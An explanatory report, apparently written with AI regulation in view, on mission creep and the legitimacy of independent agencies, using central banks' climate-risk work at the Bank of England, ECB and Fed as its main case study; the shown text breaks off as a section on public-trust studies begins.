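# Mission creep and legitimacy when existing regulators take on AI risk

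## What is mission creep, and why does it matter for independent agencies?

Mission creep is the growth of an agency's work beyond the purpose for which lawmakers gave it its powers. The phrase is usually a complaint that a body the public accepted because it did one limited job has taken up another. The complaint now extends to artificial intelligence (AI), which a government can oversee by creating a new body or by giving the work to existing regulators, such as central banks, consumer protection agencies and data protection authorities. Many of these are independent agencies, meaning public bodies that apply the law or set policy without day-to-day direction from elected politicians. Central banks have already faced this complaint over climate risk, when critics said they would lose their independence by taking on the new task.

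Agencies can be more or less independent. In *Unelected Power*, the former Bank of England deputy governor Paul Tucker (2018) looks for three attributes: control over policy instruments, job security for officials, and a budget that does not depend on a yearly vote. By that standard, the US central bank, the Federal Reserve (the "Fed"), is independent, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is only partly so because Congress sets its budget each year. Americans usually use the word more loosely and call the FTC independent because Congress barred presidents from dismissing its commissioners without a stated fault. US courts have since revisited that protection, known as for-cause removal.

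### Why legislatures create independent agencies

A legislature delegates when it gives a decision to a body that it does not direct day to day. The oldest reason for delegating is expertise. Tucker thinks expertise is necessary but not enough to justify delegation, because a panel of experts could publish its advice and leave the decision to a minister. The legal scholar Rosa Lastra gives expertise more weight in *Central Banking in a Time of Crisis* (2025). She argues that specialists decide faster and have reason to concentrate on the job the law gave them, in nuclear policy as much as in monetary policy.

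The argument economists found most persuasive concerns promises. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government free to change its plans at any time can end up worse off than one that has bound itself in advance, because the best plan today stops being the best choice once people have acted on it. Economists call this change in the best choice time inconsistency.

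Suppose unemployment settles at 5 percent whenever inflation matches what people expected, and each percentage point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by half a point. The government dislikes both unemployment and inflation, so it scores outcomes by adding the unemployment rate to one-twentieth of the square of inflation, and a lower score is better. Before an election it promises zero inflation, and employers and unions must decide whether to believe the promise when they set wages.

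| Inflation people expect | Inflation the government delivers | Unemployment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5% | 5 |
| 0% | 5% | 2.5% | 3.75 |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 6.25 |
| 5% | 0% | 7.5% | 7.5 |

If people believe the promise of zero inflation, the government does better by breaking it (3.75 against 5). Employers and unions can make the same calculation, so they expect 5 percent inflation and write it into wages. The inflation then surprises no one, and the country gets it without any extra jobs. Delivering zero inflation at that point would make matters worse.

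The figures follow the textbook model in Macmillan's *Time Inconsistency and the Tradeoff Between Inflation and Unemployment*. Unemployment is *u* = *u*ₙ − α(π − πᵉ), where *u*ₙ is the normal rate, π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expect. The government's loss is *u* + γπ², and if it is free to choose inflation, it always ends up choosing π = α/(2γ). With α = 0.5, γ = 0.05 and a normal unemployment rate of 5 percent, it chooses 5 percent inflation and its loss is 6.25. An official who minded inflation five times as much would choose 1 percent, people would expect 1 percent, and the government's loss would fall to 5.05. The government therefore does better by its own measure when it delegates the decision to someone less tempted to raise inflation.

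This problem arises even when a government wants exactly what its citizens want, as the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2004) on Kydland and Prescott's award explains. Dziuda and Pflueger (2021) list the wish to win re-election as a separate reason for independence. In the example, a government that halved its concern about inflation in an election year would end up with 10 percent inflation.

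*Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel 2026) estimates the effects of actual political pressure on a central bank. The daily schedules of US presidents from 1933 to 2016 show more than 800 personal contacts with Fed officials, including 160 under Richard Nixon and 6 under Bill Clinton. Nixon met the Fed chair, Arthur Burns, 17 times in each of the last two quarters of 1971, with an election the next year. From this burst of meetings, Drechsel estimates that half of Nixon's pressure, kept up for six months, raises prices by about 7 percent over a decade, with no gain in output or employment. The method assumes that pressure raises prices, so the findings are the size and persistence of the increase and the lack of a gain in employment. Adding Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s gives similar results, but estimates of political pressure outside the 1960s and 1970s are highly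 uncertain.

The commitment argument applies to much more than monetary policy. Lastra quotes the economist Gerald Holtham, who asked in 1993 why fiscal policy should not also be taken out of politics if monetary policy can be, since governments manipulate budgets for electoral ends even more. Tucker accepts that most of government has trouble keeping promises. So a commitment problem alone cannot justify taking a decision away from elected politicians, and a theory of delegation also needs a limit on what can be delegated.

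### Tucker's conditions

Tucker starts from legitimacy, an agency's right to be obeyed, which rests on lawful authority, fair procedure and good results. Voters can remove a bad government and keep their faith in the system of government, but they cannot vote out a central banker, so failures by unelected officials erode trust in the system itself. Judges can stop an agency from acting unlawfully, but, as Tucker argues in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, they cannot give it a democratic mandate it lacked from the start.

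Tucker would therefore allow delegation to an independent agency only after wide public debate, and only on seven conditions, which Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints:

1. Lawmakers can specify the goal.
2. Society's preferences on the matter are fairly stable, and the harm at stake is large.
3. Politicians cannot credibly commit themselves to a settled policy.
4. The instruments can be expected to work, and experts outside the agency can judge them.
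5. The agency will not have to make major choices about who gains and who loses, or about values, or shift political power.
6. The legislature is able to oversee both the agency and the policy regime.
7. Society can confer enough prestige on the officials to hold them to the goal.

Tucker also says an agency must have a goal that outsiders can monitor. A committee whose members have equal votes and serve long, staggered terms should make its decisions, and the agency should not bring criminal prosecutions or impose ruinous fines. The rules on multiple missions matter most for mission creep. Tucker lets an agency have several missions only if they are intrinsically connected, each meets the seven conditions separately, and combining them gives materially better results. Each mission then needs its own committee, and most members of each committee must sit on no other. Otherwise officials will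 favor whichever job is most visible.

Few real agencies pass Tucker's test. Tucker treats the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lending to households, as a case of over-delegation. The economics blog Money and Banking agrees that consumer protection is too politically contested to meet the conditions comfortably, and adds that moving it out of the Fed in 2010 probably helped protect the Fed. In a review of *Unelected Power*, the philosopher Jens van 't Klooster (2020) counts between 17 and more than 40 requirements, depending on how one reads the sub-clauses, and doubts that failing any one of them makes an agency illegitimate. He also doubts that central banks could ever meet the fifth condition, because they fight inflation by keeping some people out of work. Their bond purchases also affect households unequally. The Bank of England estimated that buying bonds with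 newly created money (quantitative easing) raised the wealth of the poorest tenth of households by about £3,000 each and that of the wealthiest tenth by about £350,000. These are good objections to a pass-or-fail test, but they are weaker if the conditions are treated as a scale, on which a new task can move an agency up or down.

### The Tinbergen rule and the two models of central banking

*Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies* (Tinbergen, 1952) describes an older, more mechanical limit on pursuing multiple goals. It represents an economy as a set of equations, one for each economic variable. When policymakers fix some variables at target values, the settings of the policy instruments replace them as unknowns. The number of unknowns then matches the number of equations only if there are as many instruments as targets. A central bank that has only an interest rate can aim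 at one inflation figure, but it could also hold house prices at a chosen level only by luck. A limit on mortgage lending would supply the missing second instrument.

By this reasoning, a new goal is harmless if it comes with its own tool. If it does not, lawmakers can still rank the goals. An agency must put its primary mandate first and may pursue a secondary mandate only where this does not harm the primary one. The European Central Bank (ECB), for example, has price stability as its primary mandate and support for the EU's general economic policies as its secondary one.

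Lastra describes central banking from roughly 1990 to 2007 as a narrow model built on Tinbergen's rule, in which a single agency pursued price stability, mainly by changing interest rates. The EU wrote this model into law in the Maastricht Treaty of 1992. A broader model replaced it after the 2008 financial crisis, as central banks became crisis managers, buying government debt on a huge scale. They also took on more prudential supervision, which means overseeing banks and insurers to keep them solvent and the financial system stable. The Bank of England now has three primary objectives (price stability, financial stability, and safe and sound banking), a secondary duty to support the government's economic policy, and a list of further considerations that the Treasury sends it every year.

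Lastra worries that economists made the case for independence with the narrow model in mind, and that the case does not automatically extend to an agency's wider roles. When a bank fails, public money may be at stake and ministers have to be involved. Supervisors also need independence from the banks they supervise, which is different from independence from politicians. Lastra proposes "accountable independence". Accountability is the duty to explain decisions to someone who can judge them and impose consequences, and on this view it should grow with an agency's powers.

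Van 't Klooster and Monnet (2024), in *Mandates are Never Narrow*, deny that the narrow model ever existed in law. "Price stability" is a vague phrase, and officials always had to decide what it covered. Supervisors also exercised discretion when they let banks pile up risk before 2008. This argument makes mission creep harder to identify, because there may be no fixed line for an agency to cross. It is persuasive, but it does not settle who should interpret the mandate. On that question they come close to Lastra, because they want elected bodies to help set the ECB's priorities among its secondary goals.

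### How a new task arrives

The legislature can assign the task. This is common. Carpenter (2001), in *The Political Foundations of Bureaucratic Autonomy*, cites a count of US delegations between 1947 and 1992 in which 79 percent went to existing agencies. This is not strictly mission creep, since lawmakers have widened the agency's purpose themselves. It gives the agency its best claim to legitimacy, and a later statute can take the task back. The weakness is that the lawmakers' instructions can be too vague. Congress told the US communications regulator to serve the "public convenience, interest, or necessity", which leaves nearly every political choice to the regulator. Tucker, in *How the European Central Bank and Other Independent Agencies Reveal a Gap*, remarks that central banks can stand in for elected governments "tempted to pass the buck".

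An agency can also read a new task into its existing law. The US Securities and Exchange Commission made insider trading a crime this way, decades after the 1934 statute it relied on. The ECB justified its bond purchases by interpreting sparse treaty language and, in van 't Klooster and Monnet's words, "effectively assigned itself a climate mandate". The legitimacy of this approach depends on how well the law supports the reading. An agency has a strong claim if the new risk plainly threatens its existing goal, but a weak one if it relies on a general phrase that could cover almost anything. Outside checks also vary. The EU's Court of Justice reviewed and upheld the ECB's bond-buying programs, while US courts have declined since 1929 to review monetary policy at all.

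The government of the day can also ask an agency to take on new work, as the United Kingdom's Treasury does in its annual remit letters to the Bank of England. An elected government stands behind such a request, which answers the charge that officials are drifting on their own. The legal scholar Peter Conti-Brown told Lastra that much of what looks like drift is a response to instruction from the sovereign. But a government's request can lapse with the government, and it is a form of the political influence that independence is meant to limit. A remit letter differs from President Nixon's pressure on Federal Reserve chair Arthur Burns because it has a basis in law and a public text that Parliament can read. Without those, a request can easily become politicization, the steering of an agency's decisions by party or electoral interests. Tucker would let only the legislature, or an elected executive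 using powers the legislature has given it, extend what an agency may do.

### Two predictions

One prediction is that new tasks weaken an agency. In *Mission creep, democratic accountability and central bank independence*, Lastra (2024) describes how this happens to a central bank. When the bank oversteps its mandate, or people think it has, it loses credibility and then legitimacy. The public stops trusting it to control inflation, and politicians eventually question its independence. Because the appearance of overstepping is enough to start this process, even an agency with sound legal advice is at risk. The damage should show up as missed primary goals, contested appointments, and cuts to powers or budget.

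The opposite prediction is that new work brings an agency expertise, money and, above all, allies who will defend it. This draws on the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's work on reputation. *Reputation and Public Administration* (Carpenter and Krause 2011) defines an agency's reputation as the beliefs its many audiences hold about its capacities, intentions, history and mission. Carpenter's *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001; e-book 2020) asks why the US Post Office and Department of Agriculture came to write their own policy in the early twentieth century while the Interior Department did not. It argues that their middle-level officials became known, among very different groups, for providing a service nobody else did, and politicians then found them hard to ignore. Free mail delivery to farms is an example. The postmaster general, John Wanamaker, asked Congress for money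 around 1890 and got $10,000. Trials in 1891 and 1892 showed that the service could pay its way, and Wanamaker called on the public to petition Congress. Congress refused a request for $6 million. The service grew rapidly after 1898, when postal officials began requiring a petition for each route.

Carpenter's theory does not imply that every new task will do this. In the postal case, officials chose the task, tested it cheaply and built support over years. An agency given a duty by statute with no budget has none of these advantages. Expansion also does not always follow a good reputation. Political Science Now's *Innovation without Reputation* describes two large changes in the US veterans' health system that came when the system's standing was at its lowest.

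An agency can also become stronger without being legitimate. In Carpenter's theory, successful officials launch policies that differ from what elected politicians designed, and their allies make those policies hard to stop. An agency that gained staff, funds and defenders from AI work in this way would count as a success by that theory, but could still fail most of Tucker's conditions for legitimacy.

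## What did central banks do about climate risk, and on what authority?

Central banks took up climate change long after insurers, who had worried about climate losses since the mid-1990s, and investors, who had pressed companies to publish their emissions, according to *Climate change governance by central banks in an era of interlocking crises* (Best, Paterson and colleagues, 2026). That changed in 2015, when Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, gave a speech on climate change as a danger to the financial system. Two years later eight authorities founded the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), through which central banks and supervisors share methods for managing climate risk. By 2025 it had more than 140 members.

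Central banks and their supporters have defended this work by arguing that climate change threatens financial stability, and that central banks should help cut emissions. The two arguments justify different measures and need different legal authority.

### The stability and mitigation arguments

The stability argument starts from the losses that climate change could cause banks and insurers. Physical risk comes from damage by the climate itself, such as floods that wreck the houses securing a bank's mortgages. Transition risk comes from the move away from fossil fuels, as when a new carbon tax leaves an oil producer unable to repay its loans. A supervisor responsible for keeping banks solvent has to consider such losses, even if it has no view on how fast emissions should fall.

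A similar argument applies to inflation. In *Central bank mandates, sustainability objectives and the promotion of green finance* (2021), Dikau and Volz point out that droughts and floods raise food prices, and that a carbon tax can raise prices while lowering output. A central bank that reacts only to the higher prices will raise interest rates and shrink output further. In June 2026 Swati Dhingra, a member of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee, warned that higher rates "cannot address the underlying shortage of energy or food" (BusinessGreen, *Climate risks 'no longer peripheral' to inflation and monetary policy*, 2026). But Best and colleagues observe that while officials who blame rising prices on fossil fuels have a reason to favor clean energy, those who blame the cost of green policies have a reason to hold back.

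The mitigation argument is that central banks influence who can borrow and at what price, so they should make credit cheaper for wind farms than for coal mines. This goal goes beyond price stability and financial stability. Pursuing it also creates winners and losers, which independent agencies should avoid under Tucker's conditions, so it needs much clearer authority from elected politicians.

A bank that sells its coal loans to an investment fund becomes safer, which is all the stability argument requires, but the mine keeps running and emissions stay the same. Protecting banks can even conflict with cutting emissions. Officials warned in the Bank of England's *Results of the 2021 Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES)* (2022) that banks protecting themselves might cut off carbon-heavy firms that need money to clean up. Green lending also carries risks because, as Bruegel's *Central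 banking's brave new world* notes, many green investments pay off only if governments raise the price of carbon as they have promised.

### How the tools work

The mildest tool is a supervisory expectation. The supervisor publishes a statement of what firms should do, checks each firm's progress and presses those that fall behind. In 2019 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisory arm, set out how banks and insurers should build climate risk into their management. When the Bank checked their progress, it looked at who in each firm was responsible for climate risk, what reports they received, how much risk the firm was willing to take, and how well it could measure that risk. Firms had done well at naming someone responsible but badly at measuring the risk. Few banks had built their own models, and many relied on a small number of outside suppliers.

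A stress test estimates the losses firms would suffer in a specified bad scenario. Supervisors usually model a severe recession over a few years and ask whether each bank has enough capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses. A climate stress test covers decades, and its scenarios specify carbon prices and temperatures as well as unemployment and house prices.

Collateral rules affect banks more directly. A central bank lends to commercial banks against assets they pledge, but lends less than the assets are worth in case it has to sell them. With a 10 percent discount, a bank that pledges a €100 million bond can borrow €90 million. The ECB's "climate factors" further reduce the value it assigns to assets that the move away from carbon could hurt. A 3 percent reduction would cut the loan to €87.3 million. In *Climate factors*, Gybas (2026) presents these factors as a way to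 handle climate uncertainty in the collateral framework, which is a stability argument. They also make the bonds of exposed companies slightly less useful to banks, which may raise those companies' borrowing costs.

Tilting applies to the bonds a central bank buys. Central banks have usually bought company bonds in proportion to the market, a practice called market neutrality, so a company that issued 10 percent of the eligible bonds would receive about 10 percent of the money. A tilted program might give that company only 5 percent if it polluted heavily and divide the difference among greener firms, whose borrowing costs would then fall a little. Bruegel thinks this goes too far, because it makes the central bank carry out someone else's policy.

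| Measure | Can the stability argument justify it? | Can the mitigation argument justify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory expectations | Yes | Barely, since a bank can manage its risk without cutting emissions |
| Climate stress tests | Yes | Only as information for governments |
| Lower collateral values for exposed assets | Yes, if the cut matches the risk of loss | Yes |
| Tilted bond purchases | Only to protect the central bank's own holdings | Yes |
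| Cheap loans for green projects | No | Yes |
| Lower capital requirements for green lending | Only with evidence that such lending is safer | Yes |

The Bank of England has declined to use capital requirements to address the causes of climate change. It judged that doing so would probably work less well than direct climate policy and could make banks less safe.

### The Bank of England's 2021 climate stress test

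The Bank of England launched its Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario in June 2021 and published the results in May 2022. Seven banks and building societies took part, including Barclays, HSBC and Lloyds, along with the largest life and general insurers. The seven lenders accounted for about 70 percent of bank lending to UK households and businesses. The Bank gave participants three 30-year scenarios. In Early Action, governments tighten climate policy steadily from 2021. In Late Action, they wait ten years and then act abruptly, which causes a short recession and pushes UK unemployment to 8.5 percent. In No Additional Action, they take no further climate action.

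Each firm took its loans and investments as they stood at the end of 2020, assumed they would not change for 30 years, and estimated its losses. Banks had to assess their largest corporate customers one by one and judge whether each had a credible plan for cutting emissions.

| | Early Action | Late Action | No Additional Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon price in 2050, per tonne | Just under $900 | Over $1,000 | About $30, as in 2020 |
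| Warming by 2050 | 1.8°C | 1.8°C | 3.3°C |
| Banks' loan losses | About £85 billion extra | About £110 billion extra | Loss rates just over 50% above normal |
| Fall in value of insurers' investments | 8% | 11% | 15% |

The £85 billion is inferred from the Bank's finding that climate-related loan losses were 30 percent higher in the Late Action scenario than in Early Action. In Late Action, banks' loss rates more than doubled, and about 40 percent of the extra losses fell in the first five years after governments acted. Mining, manufacturing, transport and trade had the highest loss rates.

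The No Additional Action scenario was deliberately severe. The Bank brought forward warming that scientists would expect only between 2050 and 2080, and used a projection near the top of the likely range. In this scenario, general insurers expected yearly losses to rise by about 50 percent in the United Kingdom and 70 percent abroad. Bank staff thought the UK increase could be up to four times larger than insurers estimated. Insurers' answers implied that about 7 percent of the households they covered could lose insurance, because insurers would refuse them or charge more than they could pay. So insurers that respond prudently to climate risk may pass much of it on to the public.

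The losses averaged 10 to 15 percent of firms' annual profits across all scenarios. The Bank concluded that firms could bear the cost of moving to net zero emissions without much damage to their capital. It did not use the exercise to set capital requirements.

These numbers are rough. When several banks had lent to the same company, the highest loss estimate was on average about ten times the lowest. Keeping each firm's 2020 business fixed for 30 years probably overstates losses, since banks would change whom they lend to, while leaving out trading losses understates them. The exercise supports the claim that climate change is a material risk for banks, but gives little evidence that it could make them fail.

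### The European Central Bank

The ECB relies on its secondary mandate. Under Article 127 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, it must "support the general economic policies in the Union", "without prejudice" to price stability, to help achieve the EU's aims. Article 3 of the Treaty on European Union lists those aims, which include "a high level of protection and improvement of the quality of the environment".

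No legislature told the ECB to begin climate work. Its officials inferred the task from these clauses and from their duty to protect the bank's own balance sheet. Frank Elderson, a member of its Executive Board, accepted in 2021 that the treaties do not confer "a specific mandate for ECB climate change action", but argued that they oblige the bank to take EU environmental goals into account. In 2018 Benoît Cœuré, then a board member, had noted that Article 3 also lists full employment, and asked why the ECB should not favor the industries that create the most jobs, whatever they emit.

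One answer is that EU lawmakers have since made the environment a high priority themselves, by making net zero emissions by 2050 a legal commitment. That helps, but they didn't give the ECB a role in meeting it. Bruegel would prefer member states to amend the bank's mission openly, though it accepts that the treaties are very hard to change. In 2024 French President Emmanuel Macron called for adding a climate goal to the ECB's objectives. Van 't Klooster and Monnet welcomed the debate but thought he expected too much from new wording.

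Of the three central banks, the ECB is now doing the most. It joined the NGFS in 2018, consulted in 2020 on a guide to climate risk for the banks it supervises, and set up a climate change center in 2021. In October 2022 it began to tilt its purchases of company bonds, but tilting works only while a central bank is buying, and the ECB had stopped buying such bonds by the end of 2024. Its work on collateral has continued, and in July 2026 it extended climate factors to some of the company loans that banks pledge (Reuters, *ECB extends use of certain climate factors in Eurosystem collateral framework*, 2026). That November, Hutchinson's *From recognition to integration* (2026) reviewed the ECB's progress on climate and nature risks, and the ECB published a new edition of its *Climate change indicators* (2026).

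### The Bank of England

The Bank of England's law has similar wording. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee must help "protect and enhance the stability of the financial system" and, subject to that, support "the economic policy of His Majesty's Government". The difference is that the Treasury specifies that policy in remit letters.

The Bank of England began its climate work under its financial stability objective, before the government asked for it. When critics accused its governor, Mark Carney, of mission creep in 2018, he replied that identifying any threat to financial stability was central to the Bank's job. But he opposed giving banks lower capital requirements simply for funding green projects, and said that central banks could not "substitute for governments in climate policy".

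His successor, Andrew Bailey, asked the government to add climate to the remit letters so that the Bank could steer credit, according to *Political Uncertainty in Central Bank Responses to Climate Change* (DiLeo, 2024). The Bank then attached climate conditions to its purchases of company bonds, a program it has since ended. So the Bank relied on its own reading of the law for its work on financial stability, but sought a political instruction before moving into climate mitigation.

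The instruction changed over time. In 2023 ministers told the Bank to play down its climate work, Best and colleagues report. By October 2026 the economic policy that the committee must support again included helping to "accelerate the transition to a climate resilient, nature positive and net zero economy", according to HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026). But in the covering letter the chancellor, John Healey, discussed the risks of artificial intelligence and did not mention climate. Bank officials, who have reservations about the arrangement, told members of Parliament that setting a remit every year is unusual, though they defended the core of the framework, according to Financial News' *Bank of England tells MPs annual remit setting is atypical* (2026).

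### The Federal Reserve

US law does not direct the Fed to support the government's wider policies, so Fed officials could use only the stability argument to justify acting on climate risk. In monetary policy the Fed must promote "maximum employment, stable prices, and moderate long-term interest rates", and as a supervisor it must keep banks safe and sound. Fed officials have often described this mandate as "important, but narrow", and DiLeo shows that they used it to explain why they would do less than the Europeans.

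The Fed joined the NGFS in 2020 and ran a pilot climate scenario exercise with six large banks in 2023. That October, it issued climate principles with two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The principles applied to banks with more than $100 billion in assets. They asked boards and managers to measure climate risk, build the capacity to control it, and consider scenarios that might extend beyond a bank's usual planning horizon.

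The Fed abandoned this work within two years. It left the NGFS on January 17, 2025, three days before Donald Trump's inauguration (*Federal Reserve departs from global climate risk regulatory body*, 2025). The Federal Reserve (2025) said the network's work had grown to cover issues "outside of the Board's statutory mandate". The governors voted 5–0 to leave, with two abstaining (Yung, *Federal Reserve Withdraws From Climate Consortium*). The network regretted the decision but played down the loss, noting that the Fed had been its 96th member and had led none of its workstreams, and that 143 members remained (NGFS, 2025). Two weeks later the US Treasury's insurance office also left, to carry out an executive order from Trump (U.S. Department of the Treasury, 2025).

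In October 2025 the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC withdrew the principles. They argued in *Rescission of Principles for Climate-Related Financial Risk Management for Large Financial Institutions* that existing standards already require banks to manage all material risks, and that separate climate principles could distract banks from other risks. Banks may still consider climate risk. Critics called the decision politically motivated, according to Green Central Banking's *US banking regulators withdraw climate risk principles* (2025).

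The Fed joined the NGFS in 2020 and left in 2025. Congress did not change the Fed's mandate in between, so the law alone cannot explain both decisions. The network's wider scope may be part of the reason the Fed left. The timing suggests that the election was another, although Trump was not yet in office and could not have ordered the withdrawal.

### Do mandates predict what central banks do?

Dikau and Volz made the broadest comparison of central bank mandates. They took the legal objectives of 126 central banks and monetary unions from an International Monetary Fund database and added nine central banks that had already adopted green finance policies. Of the 135, only 16 (12 percent) had a mandate that explicitly mentioned sustainable growth or development. Another 54 (40 percent), including the Bank of England and the ECB, had a duty to support government policy, which might include climate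 goals. The remaining 65 (48 percent), including the Fed, had neither.

Dikau and Volz found that 33 central banks in the last group were doing climate work anyway, but that number is a little high. Eight of the 33 were in the sample only because they had already adopted green policies. The list also counts New Zealand twice and includes Iceland, which doesn't belong there because its law tells its central bank to promote the government's economic policy.

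Even so, the wording of a mandate is a poor guide to what a central bank does. Bangladesh's central bank had neither kind of mandate, but it set up a green loan fund and told banks to put 5 percent of their lending into green projects. The central banks of Gambia, Tanzania and Zimbabwe had explicit sustainability mandates and no recorded climate activity. The Dutch central bank added "sustainable prosperity" to its own mission statement in 2011, without a change in the law, and later based much of its climate work on that phrase. DiLeo notes that Japan's central bank has no duty like the ECB's to support general economic policy, but began offering interest-free loans for climate projects in 2021.

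Dikau and Volz conclude that every central bank should take climate risk into account, because it affects prices and bank losses. They think a central bank needs a mandate to promote green finance, and that granting one is a political decision.

### Why climate and not other dangers?

The economist John Cochrane, of the Hoover Institution, accuses the ECB of driving its own mission creep. He objects to the stability argument as well as to mitigation. Banks face many other dangers, such as a war, a pandemic or a government default, and some might arrive sooner than serious climate losses. He argues that central banks that single out climate are making a political choice and presenting it as a technical one.

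Bowman (2025), the Fed's vice chair for supervision, made a similar complaint in *Statement on the Rescission of the Principles for Climate-Related Financial Risk Management*. She argued that regulators had never explained why climate deserved its own regime. Their usual tests look ahead 30 days, one year or two years, while the climate guidance set no time limit, and long-range forecasts depend heavily on their assumptions. She also feared that officials could use the privacy of bank supervision to pursue climate policy.

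Fed governor Michael Barr voted against withdrawing the principles. In his *Statement on the rescission of the principles for climate-related financial risk management* (Barr, 2025), he argued that climate losses reach banks in familiar ways, through defaults, falling asset values, sudden demands for cash and lawsuits. He cited Hurricane Helene, the California wildfires and the floods in central Texas, and complained that the regulators had offered "literally no evidence" for the change. His argument about how losses reach banks is a good answer to anyone who says climate lies outside a supervisor's mandate, but it does not explain why climate needs separate principles, since war and pandemics also cause defaults.

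The British stress test gives a better reason for treating climate risk specially. Banks have long measured ordinary credit risk, but their estimates of climate losses from the same customers differed by more than a factor of ten. Few had looked at physical risks other than inland floods and tropical cyclones, and the insurers that adapted their models most carefully usually found much larger losses. A special exercise makes sense where ordinary methods miss a danger. On this reasoning, special treatment should end once firms can measure climate risk properly, and regulators should extend it to any other danger that firms measure equally badly. The Bank of England has done some of this by running an exploratory scenario on private markets.

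Long horizons are harder to defend because, as Bowman says, a 30-year projection is speculative. But most losses in the Late Action scenario came soon after a sudden change in policy, which governments could make in any year. A supervisor could test for that over a few years and avoid most of the guesswork.

DiLeo instead replies that a central bank is not neutral when it does nothing, because it leaves climate risk to private banks and to people who prefer inaction. That may be true, but it applies to every problem a central bank might ignore, so it cannot show that climate falls within the mandate. DiLeo also says central banks should not make far-reaching choices about winners and losers without support from government policy. Cochrane's objection is therefore strongest against tilted bond purchases and cheap green loans, where officials choose which industries to help. It is weakest against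 a stress test that sets no capital requirements, provided the central bank can explain why it tested for climate risk before other dangers.

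## Did climate work weaken central banks?

In March 2021 the British chancellor, Rishi Sunak, told the Bank of England to support the government's target of net-zero emissions by 2050. Mervyn King, the Bank's governor from 2003 to 2013, objected in a letter to the Financial Times that June. In *Should Central Banks Have a Green Mandate?*, Robert Skidelsky (2021) quotes his warning that taking central banks into political areas such as climate change would weaken their independence in practice, "leading to a slow response to signs of higher inflation". By the end of 2022 inflation had passed 9 percent in the United States, the United Kingdom and the euro area.

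If King was right, central banks that took on climate work should have lost independence and then reacted late to rising prices.

### The case against climate work

According to IFA Magazine's *Mervyn King warns on inflation, criticises central banks*, King thought central banks were undermining themselves by helping to fund government deficits and by promising not to raise interest rates too soon, as well as by taking on climate work. Because Sunak had given the Bank its new climate task, King was not describing mission creep in the strict sense. Skidelsky agreed that directing money to green firms forces central banks into political decisions, but he blamed ministers for handing over their own responsibility.

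In *Central Banks and Climate Change* (2021), the legal scholar Christina Skinner examined the Fed's position under US law. She thinks the effect of climate work on the Fed's independence depends on what the Fed is trying to do. If it lends to banks in a panic after a climate disaster, or checks whether banks understand their own risks, it is reacting to a threat with tools it already has. Skinner calls this a defensive position and thinks it could strengthen the Fed by showing that officials are exercising technical judgment. But if the Fed bought green bonds, or raised capital requirements to discourage lending to oil companies, she expects its independence would suffer, especially if people thought it had acted under political pressure. She also sees few limits on how far the Fed might go once politics influences who gets credit.

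Skinner's evidence comes from earlier attempts to steer credit. In 1920 the Federal Reserve Board pressed its regional banks to refuse loans to banks financing speculation. They soon gave up, partly because officials found it impractical to separate essential from nonessential lending in peacetime. In 2008 the Fed rescued some financial firms and let others fail, and in 2010 Congress limited its emergency lending to programs with broad eligibility. So the Fed has lost a power after choosing whom to help. But its climate work never went that far. It joined a network, ran a pilot exercise and issued principles for large banks, which is close to what Skinner calls defensive.

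Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor, made a broader attack in April 2025. In *Commanding Heights* (Warsh, 2025), he accused the Fed of acting like a general-purpose government agency. He called climate change and "inclusion" politically charged issues on which it had neither the expertise nor the right to make political judgments. He said a central bank should take a position on such issues only if they plainly threatened its core mission. "Fed independence is chiefly up to the Fed," he said. Warsh has chaired the Fed since May 2026 (*Keynote remarks by Chairman Warsh*, 2026).

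Warsh thinks that straying beyond its mission led the Fed to make errors in economic policy. He also argues that stable prices had been the Fed's "plot armor", the protection that keeps a film's hero alive. Politicians and voters might have overlooked much of its mission creep if inflation had stayed low, but once inflation rose, the Fed's extra roles gave its opponents more to attack. On this second argument, climate work made the Fed's failure on inflation more damaging to the Fed, even if that work caused none of the inflation.

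Otmar Issing, the ECB's first chief economist, identified a more direct conflict in OMFIF's *Are central banks independent or almighty?*. If inflation were at the ECB's 2 percent target and governments then pushed it higher by raising carbon taxes year after year, the ECB's strategy would require it to raise interest rates in response to a climate policy it says it supports. Issing complained that the ECB had not explained what it would do. If the ECB let inflation run above target to help the green transition, King's prediction would come true.

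### The replies

Even these critics do not want central banks to ignore climate change. Skinner thinks the Fed could lose credibility if it refused to acknowledge the risk, because the public expects it to anticipate economic shocks. Issing says central banks must not appear blind to climate change.

A 2021 commentary in Daily Maverick reversed King's prediction. It accepted that a wider mandate makes success harder to judge, and that a central bank with targets it can barely influence is likely to fail. But it argued that a central bank that dismissed an emergency as somebody else's problem would look indifferent, putting its independence in real danger. It proposed using bank regulation for climate and keeping interest rates for inflation.

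Supporters such as DiLeo also argue that ignoring climate is a political choice. This is most convincing for bond purchases, since even a market-neutral program steers money to large oil and power companies. Elsewhere the argument would justify too much. Money and Banking's *Central Banks and Climate Policy* quotes Paul Tucker, who asked a House of Lords committee whether central banks should also ration credit to arms makers' suppliers, given what wars do to financial stability. The argument also does not rebut King's prediction about the consequences of acting. Doing nothing could be equally political and still weaken a central bank less, if fewer powerful people object to it.

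A note in the Texas Law Review, *A "Green New Fed"*, disputes Skinner's reading of the law. It argues that the Fed could already make banks publish the emissions they finance. It also proposes that the Fed use its emergency lending power to set up a climate "bad bank", paid for by the banks that contribute most to climate change. Congress narrowed that power in 2010, so the proposal would probably provoke the reaction Skinner fears.

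Another possible reply is to accept the prediction and give up some independence. Larsen (2025), in *Is independence compatible with climate action?*, argues from China's experience that it may not be, and that governments and central banks may need a different relationship.

### Does climate work change public trust?

Three studies tested whether climate work affects what the public thinks of a central bank. All three concern the ECB, and central bank economists wrote or co-wrote two of them. The results provide little evidence about the United States, where hostility to climate policy is stronger.

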